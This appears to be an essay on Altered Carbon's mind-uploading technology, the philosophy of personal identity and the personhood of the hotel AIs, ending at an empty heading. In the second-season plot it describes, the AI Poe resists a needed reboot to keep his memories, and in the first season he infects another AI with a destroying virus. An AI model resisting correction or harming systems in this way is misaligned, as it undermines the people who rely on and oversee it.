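# Altered Carbon: digitized minds, body-swapping and the AI hotel

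## What is Altered Carbon, and how do its stacks and sleeves work?

*Altered Carbon* is a 2002 science fiction novel by the English writer Richard K. Morgan, which Laeta Kalogridis adapted into a television series for Netflix. Both are set several centuries from now, when a small device in the spine records each person's mind so that it can continue in a new body after the old one dies. Morgan wrote two sequels about the same hero, Takeshi Kovacs. *Broken Angels* (2003) is a war novel, and *Woken Furies* (2005) takes Kovacs home to a planet in revolt. The first book won the Philip K. Dick Award for 2003, a prize for science fiction first published in the United States as a paperback; MostlyFiction's *2003 Philip K. Dick Winner* dates the announcement to April 2004. Netflix released ten episodes in February 2018 and eight more in February 2020, then cancelled the series that August. Joel Kinnaman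 played Kovacs in the first season and Anthony Mackie in the second. TVLine's *Altered Carbon Cancelled At Netflix* (2020) pointed out that the story's body-swapping made this change easy.

In a 2002 interview that Bullock republished in *From The Vault* (2014), Morgan said the idea came from an argument with a Buddhist about karma, the doctrine that suffering in this life answers for wrongs done in an earlier one. Morgan objected that nobody remembers an earlier life, so the wrongdoer was effectively somebody else, and he decided to build a crime story on that injustice. He wasn't religious, so he needed a technological substitute for reincarnation. He took it from older science fiction, and named the writer Robert Sheckley and an episode of the original *Star Trek* as precedents.

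Kovacs is a former Envoy, one of the soldiers whom the ruling United Nations Protectorate trains to fight in unfamiliar bodies. He is serving a long sentence on his home planet, Harlan's World, when Laurens Bancroft has his mind sent to Earth. Bancroft is 357 years old and immensely rich, a Meth (short for Methuselah) in the slang of the time. He recently died, and the police think he killed himself. Bancroft, restored from a backup that lacks his last two days, is sure he was murdered and hires Kovacs to find the killer. Kovacs wakes in the body of Elias Ryker, a jailed policeman and the lover of Kristin Ortega, the officer who investigated Bancroft's death. The trail leads to Reileen Kawahara, a crime boss who owns a brothel aboard an airship. A Catholic prostitute died violently there, and a proposed law would let the authorities bring her back to testify. Kawahara asked Bancroft to help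 her stop the law and he refused, so she and Bancroft's wife Miriam had him drugged. While drugged, he killed a prostitute. He then killed himself, as the police had thought, to be rid of the memory.

### From recording to real death

Every child in this future receives a cortical stack at the age of one, and from then on it continuously records its owner's memories and personality. The series calls a mind in this form digital human freight, or DHF. In a passage from the novel quoted in *(Cyber) Punk's Not Dead* (Kečan, 2019), Kovacs describes the stack as a tough little casing about as big as a cigarette end, with fine connectors sticking out of it. Morgan explains little about how a device could capture a mind. He told Bullock that he was not one of the "respect-the-physics types", and he put his effort into the law and the economics instead.

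In the series, a sleeve is any body that a stored mind uses. If the body dies but the stack survives, the owner has suffered only "sleeve death," and someone can remove the stack and store it. A stored mind experiences nothing and resumes in exactly the condition in which the recording stopped. In the opening chapter printed on Random House's *Altered Carbon* page, the Envoys' trainers therefore tell recruits to let go of fear before storage, because a person who goes in panicking will come out panicking. In *Broken Angels*, dealers also sell the stacks of dead soldiers by weight. Kovacs and his partners buy ten kilograms, but only seven of those stacks ever get new bodies.

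Resleeving means putting a stored mind into a new body. Kovacs wakes in a tank of gel, clutching at wounds that belonged to his last body. A doctor warns him of minor aches and certifies that his mind arrived intact. He then signs, in another man's handwriting, an agreement that leases him to Bancroft for up to six weeks. Even after nearly twenty years of practice, he finds looking in the mirror the hardest part. For a few moments he sees a stranger looking at him, and then the face becomes his own reflection. A sleeve also keeps the effects of its earlier life, and this one has a smoker's lungs, a scarred forearm and what feels like a military upgrade to the nerves. Synthetic sleeves are cheaper, and the authorities often use them for parole hearings, but Kovacs complains that all food tastes of sawdust in them. According to MacDonald's *Altered Carbon Dictionary*, a glossary of the series,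 almost everyone feels disoriented in a new sleeve, and a mind that has passed through too many can go insane.

Few people in the novel live forever, though most could afford at least one new body. Only the very rich can replace a body before it wears out. Everyone else has to grow old again in each new body, and Kovacs thinks few have the stamina to do that more than twice. After that, most choose to go into storage and come out occasionally for family events. In the passage Kečan quotes, even those visits become less frequent as new generations who never knew them come along.

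A stored mind is data, so a transmitter can send it anywhere with a receiver. This is called needlecasting, and it is how Kovacs reaches Earth without boarding a ship. It also makes remote backup possible. Bancroft's system copies his mind to a distant store every 48 hours, so if the stack in his neck is destroyed, he loses only his memories since the last copy. The same copying would let a person run in two bodies at once, which is called double-sleeving and is illegal. In the novel, a computer virus can scramble a stored mind, and Kovacs has an accomplice put it into Kawahara's backup before he destroys her stack.

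A computer can also run a stored mind without a body, inside a simulated world that feels real. Police use these worlds to question victims of violence, therapists use them to treat trauma, and torturers use them too. Kawahara keeps Kovacs's partner Sarah in virtual storage and threatens to have her tortured there if he will not drop the case. Prisons also store convicts' minds, and other people may rent or buy the convicts' bodies during the sentence. On release, as Morgan says in Penguin Random House's *Interview with Richard K. Morgan, author of Woken Furies*, convicts wake in whatever body the jail has available. Someone like Kovacs experiences nothing during the sentence, so the punishment is the loss of decades and of his body. Elsewhere in the trilogy, prisoners serve their time awake in a virtual world.

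Real death comes when the stack is destroyed and no backup exists. Only the wealthy keep backups, so for most people losing the stack is enough. An energy weapon can destroy a stack, as can the grenade that Kovacs uses on Kawahara. Ortega works for the police's Organic Damage Division, a name that makes killing a body sound close to property damage.

### Catholics and Resolution 653

Stacks should make murder riskier, because the police can revive a victim whose stack is intact and ask who the killer was. Catholics have stacks too, but they refuse resleeving because they "don't believe you can digitize a human being without losing the soul", a line Kečan quotes from the novel. Killers therefore know that a dead Catholic will never give evidence. In the series, a Neo-Catholic's stack carries code that bars anyone from reviving its owner, even for an interview in virtual reality, according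 to TheWrap's *‘Altered Carbon’ Explainer*.

Resolution 653 would end the exemption. In the novel, it is a proposal before the United Nations to let the authorities temporarily bring dead Catholics back to testify. Kovacs walks past a crowd protesting against it on his first day on Earth, and it passes at the end of the book. In the series, it has recently failed by the time it comes up, and it serves as a test case for the Protectorate's courts.

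The main argument for the resolution is that it would protect the living, because murderers would have no reason to prefer Catholic victims if every victim could testify. Supporters also want justice for the dead, whom the police want to give a voice, as Molhoek puts it in a chapter on the series. But in the series' version of the doctrine, waking a Neo-Catholic's stack condemns its owner to Hell, and no court would ask a living witness to accept that. Catholic Stand's *Bodies as Commodities in Altered Carbon* objects that the resolution would take away a Catholic's right not to be forced back to life. It adds that the justice Catholics seek includes having no part in a society that treats persons as material.

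A compromise is hard to find. Asking people in advance whether they would testify helps only those who say yes, and killers can still safely target those who say no. The resolution therefore does little unless it applies to people who would refuse. In the series, Ortega also comes to suspect that somebody in government is faking conversions by adding the religious code to the stacks of murder victims who may never have been believers. That is a strong reason to check whether a refusal is genuine, but it does not show that the police may override genuine refusals.

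### What the series changed

Kalogridis kept most of the murder plot but rewrote the history behind it. The largest change concerns the Envoys. In an interview on Penguin Random House's page for *Broken Angels*, Morgan explained why his Protectorate needs them. Its data travels faster than light but its ships don't, so troops sent by ship against a rebellious colony would arrive years or centuries late. Soldiers' minds can be sent quickly, but ordinary soldiers would wake confused, in strange bodies and the wrong gravity, against people fighting on their own ground. Envoy training conditions the mind, so it still works in a new body. Envoys can crush a revolt almost anywhere, and the Protectorate fears them enough to bar former members from positions of power. Most who leave become mercenaries or criminals, as Kovacs did.

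In the series, the Envoys are rebels who want to destroy stack technology because of the inequality it has caused. Government troops have wiped out all of them except Kovacs, who had deserted from the government side to join them. Their leader is Quellcrist Falconer. In Morgan's novel, she is a legendary revolutionary who died long before Kovacs was born and whose sayings he likes to quote. The series makes her his teacher, his great love, and the inventor of the stack, which she now wants to destroy. It also makes Kawahara, a gangster unrelated to Kovacs in the novel, his sister.

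These changes give Kovacs a personal stake in nearly everything. LitReactor's *Book vs. Television* (2018) criticizes this, arguing that a large universe feels smaller when one family is behind every major event. In the novel, Kovacs is a tired ex-soldier who acts even though he knows how little he can change. The reviewer thought the series greatly improved the secondary characters, especially the AI that runs Kovacs's hotel, which appears as Jimi Hendrix in the book and Edgar Allan Poe on screen. Morgan attributed part of the difference to nationality. He told Inverse that "revolution" makes him think of the streets of Budapest in 1956, while Kalogridis and most Americans think of the War of Independence, with battles in woods and hills, and the series accordingly puts its rebels in a forest.

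The novels and the series also disagree about where stacks come from. Morgan told Penguin Random House that the books never state it outright, but their working assumption is that humans invented sleeving, building on the computing and biotechnology of our own time. His vanished aliens, the Martians, left behind star charts that led people to habitable planets. In the series, the aliens are called the Elders, and humans build stacks from Elder technology and material. Spry also notes this difference in *6 questions and theories you need to remember for Altered Carbon Season 2*. (Kečan gives the novel's technology an alien origin too, which fits the series but not Morgan's account.) By the second season, the alien metal is itself a threat. The showrunner Alison Schapker told Syfy that stack users never imagine the metal holds a copy of an alien consciousness to which they are now vulnerable.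 In Morgan's version, the people who built, sold and regulated stacks are to blame for whatever goes wrong with them, and the series keeps this criticism while adding a danger that nobody in the story chose.

### Cyberpunk and human nature

Critics usually classify the novel as cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction that developed in the 1980s around William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984). The writer Bruce Sterling summarized cyberpunk as low life and high tech. Publishers Weekly's *Altered Carbon* review called the book a hybrid of *Neuromancer* and Norman Spinrad's *Deus X*. Morgan came to cyberpunk through Gibson's short stories. Reviewers kept calling Gibson the Raymond Chandler of science fiction, and Morgan told Locus in *Richard K. Morgan* (2004) that he had to find out who Chandler was. He read crime fiction for years afterwards, and he counts the film *Blade Runner* among the novel's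 main inspirations. He also credits Poul Anderson, a writer from an older generation, whose stories introduced him to morally ambiguous characters in science fiction.

The scholar Paweł Frelik argues that Morgan's trilogy explores at length what transferable minds would do to people and societies. Digitized minds were a trademark of early cyberpunk, he says, but very few of its central texts explored their short-term or long-term effects, and none did so at length. This fits Morgan's own account. He admits to lifting the technology from other writers and says the fun started when he had to make it work in a social and political setting. The storage sentences, the leased bodies and the fight over Resolution 653 all come from that second stage. Frelik also thinks Morgan breaks with early cyberpunk by taking politics seriously and by refusing to treat the body as something a mind can simply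 leave behind.

Morgan doubts that the people in his future would differ much from us. He told Penguin Random House that human nature evolved over hundreds of thousands of years and that a few centuries of invention will not remake it. He cites Shakespeare, whose characters' motives we still understand easily. But in Morgan's future, the wealthy can avoid death and convicts return to a world that has moved on by decades, and he expects deep alienation to follow.

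Morgan's own characters pose some challenge to this claim. Ortega says of the Meths that anyone who lives that long starts to think he is God and stops caring about people who are only thirty or forty. Morgan could answer that kings have always been arrogant, and that the Meths just have more years in which to be so. The Envoys are harder to explain, because he concedes that their conditioning destroys parts of the normal personality and that the result may not be wholly human. But the Protectorate deliberately altered their minds, and Morgan's claim is about what happens to people when only their circumstances change.

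## Is the person who wakes in a new body the same person?

Most characters in *Altered Carbon* assume that whoever wakes in a new sleeve is the person whose mind was on the stack. Philosophers who write about mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer or copying of a human mind into a computer, are much less sure. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) explains the worry by imagining a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would think and feel exactly as he does, but if somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival wouldn't save him. So being exactly like a person is not enough to be that person, and a man who wakes with all of Kovacs's memories might only believe he is Kovacs.

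A digitized mind might also not be conscious. This matters most for synthetic sleeves and virtual worlds, since an ordinary sleeve has a living brain. Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with circuits that behave identically, so the person's behavior doesn't change. If consciousness needed living cells, it would either vanish when one tiny part was replaced or fade away while the person sincerely reported that nothing was different. He finds both hard to believe, and concludes that a good enough upload would be conscious. Some philosophers hold that only biological systems can be conscious. Even if Chalmers is right, the upload might not be the same person as the original.

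### Who died when Bancroft died?

Bancroft's death is the simplest case in the story, because there is never more than one of him alive at a time.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Bancroft's system sends a copy of his mind to the remote store. |
| Days 0 to 2 | Bancroft goes on living. While drugged, he kills a prostitute. |
| Day 2 | Before the next copy is due, he kills himself and destroys his stack. |
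| Afterwards | The Day 0 copy wakes in a cloned body, remembers nothing later than Day 0, and hires Kovacs. |

On a biological theory of identity, a person survives only as long as a particular brain or organism does. The man of Day 2 is therefore dead, and Kovacs's client is a different person who now has his memories, wife and money. The theory also implies that the original Laurens Bancroft died long before the story begins, when he gave up the body he was born in.

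Psychological theorists look for continuity of memory and character instead. The client remembers Bancroft's whole life up to Day 0, so by this test he is Bancroft. But the man who lived through the next two days also passes the test, and the client has no psychological connection to anything that man did in them, so Bancroft's mental life branched at Day 0. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) still dominates the subject, favoured a version on which identity requires continuity that does not branch. Taken strictly, this version has the odd result that whether the man alive on Day 1 was Bancroft depends on whether technicians later ran his backup.

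A closest-continuer theorist can avoid this by holding that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Bancroft is then the man on Day 1 until that man dies, and the client afterwards. Everyone in the story treats him roughly this way, as a man with a two-day gap in his memory. But as Chalmers notes, this view makes a person's survival depend on facts outside that person, such as whether a rival continuer exists.

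Bancroft's plan relies on the comparison with a memory gap, and I think the comparison is weaker than he supposes.

A patient given a sedative that blocks memory forgets an afternoon, but the brain that lived through it continues, whereas nothing continues from Bancroft's last two days. When he pulls the trigger, he can expect a man very like him to wake up, but nothing he is thinking or feeling at that moment will lead to that man's first thought.

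The killing happened during this gap, which also raises a question of guilt. By the reasoning in Morgan's complaint about karma, the client is innocent because he cannot remember the crime. He has a stronger defence than forgetting, since his mind comes from a copy made before the crime. The police in the series arrest him anyway. They have a practical reason to do so, because otherwise any Meth could commit a murder between backups, kill himself and wake up blameless. But that reason applies whether or not the client is the same person as the killer, so it doesn't settle the question of identity.

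### Uploading all at once or bit by bit

Chalmers describes three main ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record it layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no living neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would use a scanner fine enough to record a working brain without harming it. A cortical stack is also nondestructive, since it records for a lifetime while the brain keeps working.

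His argument for pessimism starts from a nondestructive case, in which a scanner uploads Dave without hurting him. This leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. On this argument, destructive uploading would kill Dave and leave a copy.

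The argument for optimism starts with gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. No single month's change seems large enough to end his life, and if Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before, the wholly artificial Dave at the end is the original Dave. The surgeons could also do this over hours, minutes or seconds. If speed makes no difference, Dave also survives when they replace everything at once.

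The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers leans towards optimism, though he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading himself. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. Of these, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies.

Much of the later dispute concerns the step from slow replacement to copying. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that either both preserve the person or neither does. They describe an intermediate case in which artificial neurons replace all the living ones in an instant. This could produce exactly the same artificial brain as scanning and copying, only microns from the old brain instead of perhaps light-years away. No particular distance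 or speed looks like the point at which a person would die.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters even for trees. A tree that renews its parts over the years is the same tree, but replacing all its cells at once would produce a new one. He attributes the difference to immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier states cause its later ones. Slow replacement preserves much of this causation and copying preserves very little, so even a perfect reconstruction of a crumbled Michelangelo statue would be a replica. If Weber is right, Dave may survive his 100 months, but Bancroft's backup is only a replica of him.

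Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic even about gradual uploading. According to Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, they argue that however long uploading takes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new mind is born. Chalmers answers that there is no such moment if devices replace the neurons one by one. That may save gradual uploading, but it doesn't apply to stacks. A stored mind is inert until somebody puts it in a sleeve or runs it on a computer, so resleeving has the kind of moment that worries Corabi and Schneider.

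### Two Kovacses and one pardon

Near the end of the first season, Kovacs has himself copied so that he can be in two places. One Kovacs leaves the hotel with Miriam Bancroft to draw off an assassin, and the other goes aboard his sister's airship. Double-sleeving is illegal, and the authorities later tell him his pardon covers only one person. They will erase one of the two men but let them choose which. The Kovacses settle it with rock-paper-scissors. The winner then visits Ortega and confirms that he is the one who was on the airship.

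Chalmers's pessimistic argument is weaker here than in Dave's case, because it depends on BioDave's stronger claim to be Dave. Neither Kovacs has the body he was born in, and both minds come from stack data. A closest-continuer theorist has to declare a tie or find some small difference to break it. Corabi and Schneider's reasoning suggests that neither man is the Kovacs who grew up on Harlan's World. Even so, each would be a person, and the game would still decide which of them dies.

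*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) credits the theory of branching identity to Michael Cerullo. Its defenders say both men are Kovacs. Cerullo points to patients who stay conscious after losing half their brain. If either half can carry a person's consciousness on its own, it would be strange for the survival of both halves to end it. Weir objects that if two things are one, whatever is true of one must be true of the other, yet only one Kovacs confronted his sister on the airship. So Cerullo must either give up that principle or treat a person as a type that can have many examples.

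Goldwater thinks that anyone who believes in uploading has to take the second option. As a child, he wondered why the paper his father faxed was still in the machine afterward. A fax machine sends only information, which the receiver prints on another sheet. He argues that uploading likewise transfers only information, so a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, like a novel. A novel survives the destruction of its manuscript if other copies exist, but a painting that burns is lost even if a good reproduction remains. Most theories of identity treat people as more like paintings, and Goldwater concludes that those theories rule out uploading. He takes no position on whether people could be like novels.

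If they could, the two Kovacses would be copies of one work, and erasing either would be like pulping one copy of a book that is still in print. But by the time they play, the copies no longer match. Goldwater allows that a novel can change through revision, but the Kovacses are more like two revisions of the same draft. He leaves it to believers in uploading to say when such revisions become different works.

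His comparison also separates two procedures that the story treats as equivalent. Moving a stack from one spine to another is like posting a letter, because the object itself travels, whereas needlecasting is like sending a fax. If Kovacs is a particular thing housed in his stack, he could survive any number of moves between bodies but not a transmission to another planet, so the man who wakes on Earth at the start of the novel would already be a copy.

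Weir's own argument is about transhumanists, who hope that technology will carry people beyond ordinary human limits and who want to upload their minds so that they can go on living. Following Parfit, Weir argues that this desire makes sense only if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact, as it would be if each person had an indivisible soul. But transhumanists expect uploading to work because they think a person is a pattern of memories and traits, and a pattern can persist to a greater or lesser degree. It is then partly up to us how much of the pattern must remain for someone to count as the same person, and Parfit concluded that nothing important could depend on such a choice. He also asked "how can a double success be a failure?", because he thought it absurd to welcome one upload but dread two.

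Ernest Sosa's reply to Parfit is that we should simply start valuing the pattern. Someone who loves cubes and learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces should value those solids. Weir answers with someone who prizes amethyst because it supposedly prevents drunkenness. On learning that it is ordinary violet quartz, that person can reasonably stop prizing it. I find neither analogy decisive,

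 since each assumes an answer to whether identity was ever more than the pattern.

David Lewis tried to keep survival important by supposing that two people share one body and one past until they are copied, and then separate. Weir tests this on a case almost exactly like Kovacs's, in which an upload runs on two computers and somebody then destroys one. As Lewis conceded, one of the two people ends with the destroyed computer, and the person who lives on is continuous with his past but is not him.

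Parfit's view makes the game of rock-paper-scissors look reasonable, but its timing matters. Before the copying, Kovacs would have little reason to fear a plan to erase one of the two, because the other would keep all his memories and intentions. By the time they play, each has experiences that the other lacks. Like Bancroft on Day 2, the loser will be survived by somebody much like him who continues from an earlier point. Ortega evidently cares about the difference, or the winner would have no reason to tell her where he had been.

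### The old copy in season 2

The memory gap is much longer in the second season. Colonel Carrera, who turns out to be Kovacs's former commander Jaeger, wakes an old copy of Kovacs to hunt the current one. The copy has none of the later memories that turned Kovacs against the Protectorate. Carrera wins him over by blaming Kovacs for their sister's death. Kovacs did kill her at the end of the first season, but the copy regards her killer as another man, much as the restored Bancroft might.

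Both men are continuous with the same young soldier, but not with each other. The series treats the older Kovacs's sacrifice in the finale as an important loss even though the younger one survives, which implies that descent from the soldier is not enough. Its last scene hints that the hotel's AI saved a copy of the older man before its own reboot, and this is good news only if the younger man cannot replace him. Parfit suggests that concern should weaken as the connections weaken, which fits all three cases better than any all-or-nothing rule. The restored Bancroft has lost two days, while the young Kovacs lacks the experiences that made the older man who he was.

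### What the sleeve brings with it

All these arguments assume that the stack holds the whole person. Fernández Menicucci points out in *Mors Dei, Vita Mea* (2021) that an organic sleeve still has its own brain, and that neither Morgan nor Kalogridis explains why that brain doesn't conflict with the new stack. The omission matters because Chalmers's optimism is about an upload that reproduces everything relevant in the original brain. Resleeving might meet that condition if the stack rewrites the sleeve's brain to match the old one. If the stack merely sends signals to a brain shaped by someone else's life, the result is a mixture of the two people.

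The novel suggests a mixture. Kovacs is wearing the body of Ortega's lover, and Fernández Menicucci observes that the two bodies are drawn to each other regardless of who is in charge. She describes Morgan's sleeves as having a "residual consciousness", and notes that Kovacs reflects more than once that most of the psyche is in the body. He also struggles with a craving for nicotine. This fits Frelik's view that Morgan's minds cannot simply leave the body behind. Both critics therefore find the novel less dualist than the slogan that your body is not who you are. (Frelik does add that Morgan's characters value their first body no more than later ones, which fits the slogan quite well.)

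In the series, love for someone tends to continue when their mind moves to a new body. Quellcrist has lost her memory when she meets Kovacs in an unfamiliar body, but she still feels the bond between them. Vernon Elliot's wife returns in a man's body, and her family is as attached to her as before. Fernández Menicucci takes such scenes as a hint that people in the series have something like a soul.

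The attraction between the bodies is evidence that a stack does not carry all of a person's feelings. It is weaker evidence that Kovacs does not survive, because hormones, drugs and illness change what people want without making them somebody else. The objection becomes more serious over time, because someone who spends decades with another body's habits and desires may become very different from the person on the original recording. Two copies in different bodies would start to differ as soon as they woke.

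### Brain emulation in 2026

Nobody has built anything close to a stack. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the causes at work inside a brain as well as its outward behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would only simulate the writer, and would probably invent a childhood memory if the diary left it out. The report found that no method had yet recorded a whole brain in any animal, neuron by neuron and signal by signal. Maps of the brain's wiring are further along, though researchers can make them only by slicing up a dead brain. Researchers published the wiring of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024, and that of a male's full central nervous system, with over 166,000, in September 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous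 system*). A human brain has about 86 billion. In November 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reported on a model that links the fly's wiring to its 96 leg muscles. When researchers prompted the digital fly to turn, some of its neurons showed activity like that of living flies. Realistic movement alone proves little, however. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes connecting a worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and training an artificial network to translate between them. The hybrid was biologically meaningless, but it walked like a real fly. Hobbyists have since used the male fly's wiring to play video games, but nobody has uploaded a fly, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

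## Is the hotel a person, a business or a servant?

Kovacs spends much of the story living inside an artificial mind. In the novel, he rents a room at the Hendrix, a hotel whose AI takes the form of the guitarist Jimi Hendrix. In the series, the AI is Poe, who looks and talks like the writer Edgar Allan Poe and runs a hotel called The Raven. (Some episode guides call it the Evermore, and the hotel of the second season, on Harlan's World, is the Nevermore.)

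Calling such an AI a person can mean that the law lets it own property and sign contracts, that harming it is wrong for its own sake, or that the people around it treat it as an equal. These don't always go together. For example, a company can own a building even though it can't suffer.

### The Hendrix and the dying brothel

Frelik describes the Hendrix as a legal entity that operates its own licensed business. Legally, then, the hotel is freer than its guest, who is on lease to Bancroft. But a licence is little evidence of moral status. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, distinguish natural persons, who deserve rights because of what they are, from juristic persons such as companies, which have some of the same rights for convenience. They note that the idea of juristic persons is traditionally traced to Pope Innocent IV, whose 1250 commentary on Church law explained how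 monasteries could have certain rights. Since a monastery has no soul, its rights differed in kind from a human being's. The Hendrix's licence gives it the same kind of legal standing as a monastery.

Frelik finds better evidence in the AI that runs a virtual brothel. Kovacs wants Bancroft to believe he killed himself to keep an infection from reaching his clones. To make the story plausible, Kovacs has the hacker Irene Elliot plant the mind-scrambling Rawling virus in a brothel where Bancroft could have caught it. The virus destroys the brothel's AI. Kovacs feels "a vague pang of guilt" and pictures the AI "thrashing like a man in an acid vat" as its consciousness shrinks to nothing. Frelik takes this as clear recognition that the machine is a person.

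Fernández Menicucci sees the novel's AIs as little more than "sophisticated vending machines", with a few human traits to make them less off-putting. The sales manager in a weapon shop comes across as useless and irritating, and the Hendrix as useful but uninteresting. People deal with either only to get goods or a service.

Her comparison doesn't fit the brothel scene, because Kovacs imagines the attack from the AI's side, which nobody does for a broken vending machine. But his guilt shows only that he thinks the AI could suffer. A driver who runs over a dog may feel guilty without thinking the dog was a person, so Frelik's conclusion goes further than the passage supports. The faintness of the guilt is weak evidence either way, because by this point Kovacs has killed the staff of an entire clinic.

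Fernández Menicucci's reading better describes how people behave towards AIs. Kovacs has the brothel AI destroyed to support a lie, even though he feels guilty about it. The novel's AIs seem to have some legal standing and moral weight, but nobody treats them as equals.

### From Hendrix to Poe

The guitarist's estate refused to license his image for the series because of its violence. Kalogridis chose Poe instead and gave him a Victorian hotel, which she thought would contrast well with the futuristic city outside.

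The replacement is also a much larger character. Fernández Menicucci says that software with a purely functional role in the novel has become a "sapient, sentient species" on screen. Poe can form a solid body from millions of tiny robots that assemble around his holographic image. In the story, he chose his name, gloomy decor, old-fashioned clothes and elaborate manners in homage to his favourite author.

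Fernández Menicucci argues that Poe takes inspiration from the writer without believing that he is the writer, and that Quellcrist Falconer did something similar. She was born Nadia Makita and renamed herself after a bird from Harlan's World. If a human can build an identity out of borrowed material, Poe's imitation alone doesn't show that he lacks one.

### Lizzie Elliot's therapist

On Kovacs's first visit to The Raven, a hitman tries to kidnap him, and Poe saves his new guest. A good security system could have done the same, but Poe's work with Lizzie Elliot is harder to explain as hotel service.

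Lizzie is the daughter of Vernon Elliot, a former marine. She worked as a prostitute until Miriam Bancroft attacked her, and her father now keeps her mind in a virtual world, where she is too traumatized to speak. Kovacs wants Elliot's help at a party, and in exchange Poe will treat Lizzie. Around this time Poe also returns to a group of AI hoteliers who haven't seen him for 50 years. They mock his interest in humans, and he leaves in disgust. Lizzie makes progress under Poe's treatment and has a setback when her father interrupts, but by the end she has fully recovered and become an expert fighter.

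In these scenes, Poe, the therapist, and Lizzie, his patient, are both software. Nobody in the series doubts that Lizzie is a person, although she has no body until the last episode, and then only a synthetic one. So if Poe is not a person, the reason can't be that he runs on a computer or lacks flesh. The remaining difference is that Lizzie's mind began in a human brain and his did not.

That difference could matter as evidence of consciousness. Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one gives some reason to think that a copied brain would be conscious, but it doesn't cover an AI that wasn't copied from a brain. An engineer with a real Poe would have to worry about this. But Fernández Menicucci points out that the series takes the consciousness of its AIs for granted. Once viewers accept that Poe can suffer, his origin is a poor reason to discount his suffering.

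Kovacs next needs the same false story about Bancroft as in the novel, but in the series Poe plants the virus, infecting another hotel AI during a card game. Lizzie's mother then fakes footage of Bancroft entering a brothel run by the infected AI. In the novel, Kovacs feels a pang of guilt over the equivalent attack. If AIs count morally, Poe has done something close to murder, and anyone who regards him as a person should also hold him responsible for it.

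Soon afterwards, Kawahara's assassin infects The Raven with a virus that seems to destroy Poe. Poe goes to say goodbye to Lizzie, and she persuades him to send her mind through the network to Kawahara's airship. There she takes over a synthetic body and saves Kovacs and his friends.

### Poe and Dig 301

In the second season, set 30 years later, Poe's code is corrupt and his memory is getting worse. Kovacs keeps telling him to reboot, but Poe resists because rebooting would probably erase his memories and personality. In the meantime, he goes on working. When the planet's governor condemns Kovacs to a televised fight to the death, Poe tries to rescue him and works with Dig 301, an archaeological AI, to disrupt the arena's power supply. Later he escapes from a virtual world by spreading the fault in his own code.

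Kovacs can still fire Poe, and he does when a bounty hunter finds out where Kovacs is staying. He hires Dig instead. Poe returns to help in the last episodes, and by then he accepts that he can't keep functioning without a reboot. The reboot begins during the final battle, when the others need him. Three months later, he reappears with no memory of any of them. Dig has taken over the Nevermore and renamed herself Annabel, presumably after Edgar Allan Poe's poem "Annabel Lee".

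### Is Poe a pet?

Fernández Menicucci argues that Poe plays the role of a pet rather than a friend. When Kovacs explains why he wants Poe with him, he mentions loyalty and usefulness. Poe always calls him "sir". Kovacs repeatedly demands that Poe reboot, knowing what Poe is likely to lose. Poe's love for Lizzie leads nowhere, and his only relationship between equals is with Dig. In his last conversation with Poe, Kovacs finally calls him human, which Fernández Menicucci compares to an owner patting a faithful animal goodbye while a vet puts it down.

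Poe's decisions don't fit this description well. An owner can put down a dog without its agreement, but Kovacs has to ask Poe, who refuses for most of the season. Poe's fondness for humans is also his own. His job or design is unlikely to explain it fully, since the other hoteliers find it ridiculous.

"Servant" seems closer. Kovacs trades Poe's labour for Elliot's help and fires Poe when Poe displeases him, which is how people treat staff. A servant can have skills, opinions and a private life and still work for somebody who values him mainly for his usefulness. This description keeps the strongest part of Fernández Menicucci's case, that Kovacs gives the orders, but drops the suggestion that Poe has no judgment of his own.

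Kovacs has a defence over the reboot, because Poe's lapses endanger everyone who depends on him. In the final battle, Poe drops out midway through the fighting. A friend might well urge a sick colleague to accept a risky treatment for similar reasons. But the reboot would leave Poe unable to remember his own life, and a friend would surely hesitate longer than Kovacs does.

Fernández Menicucci has two complaints about Kovacs calling Poe human. Kovacs says it with a cynical idea of humanity as something broken, and both he and Poe seem to regard it as the greatest honour an AI could receive. The second complaint is more serious, because treating the remark as an honour makes resemblance to humans the test of whether anyone matters. In Kovacs's favour, Poe had taken a human name and manners before they met, so the remark is probably what he most wants to hear. The hoteliers who laughed at Poe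 might have found it insulting. The remark also comes too late to change how Kovacs and Poe treat each other, because Poe is about to lose his memory of it and Kovacs is about to die.

The writers may have intended some of this discomfort. Fernández Menicucci herself says that the editing draws attention to how unfairly Kovacs treats Poe. She objects more broadly that the series offers only two kinds of non-human. Poe and Dig are eager to please, while the last surviving Elder is monstrous and has to die. The mocking hoteliers belong to neither group, but they are minor characters. She contrasts the series with *Westworld*, an HBO show about a theme park full of artificial people. *Westworld* tells much of its story from their side and has one of them lead a revolution. *Altered Carbon* mostly follows its humans, and conflict between them and non-human minds comes up only as a subplot in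 the second season.

### Who can erase whom

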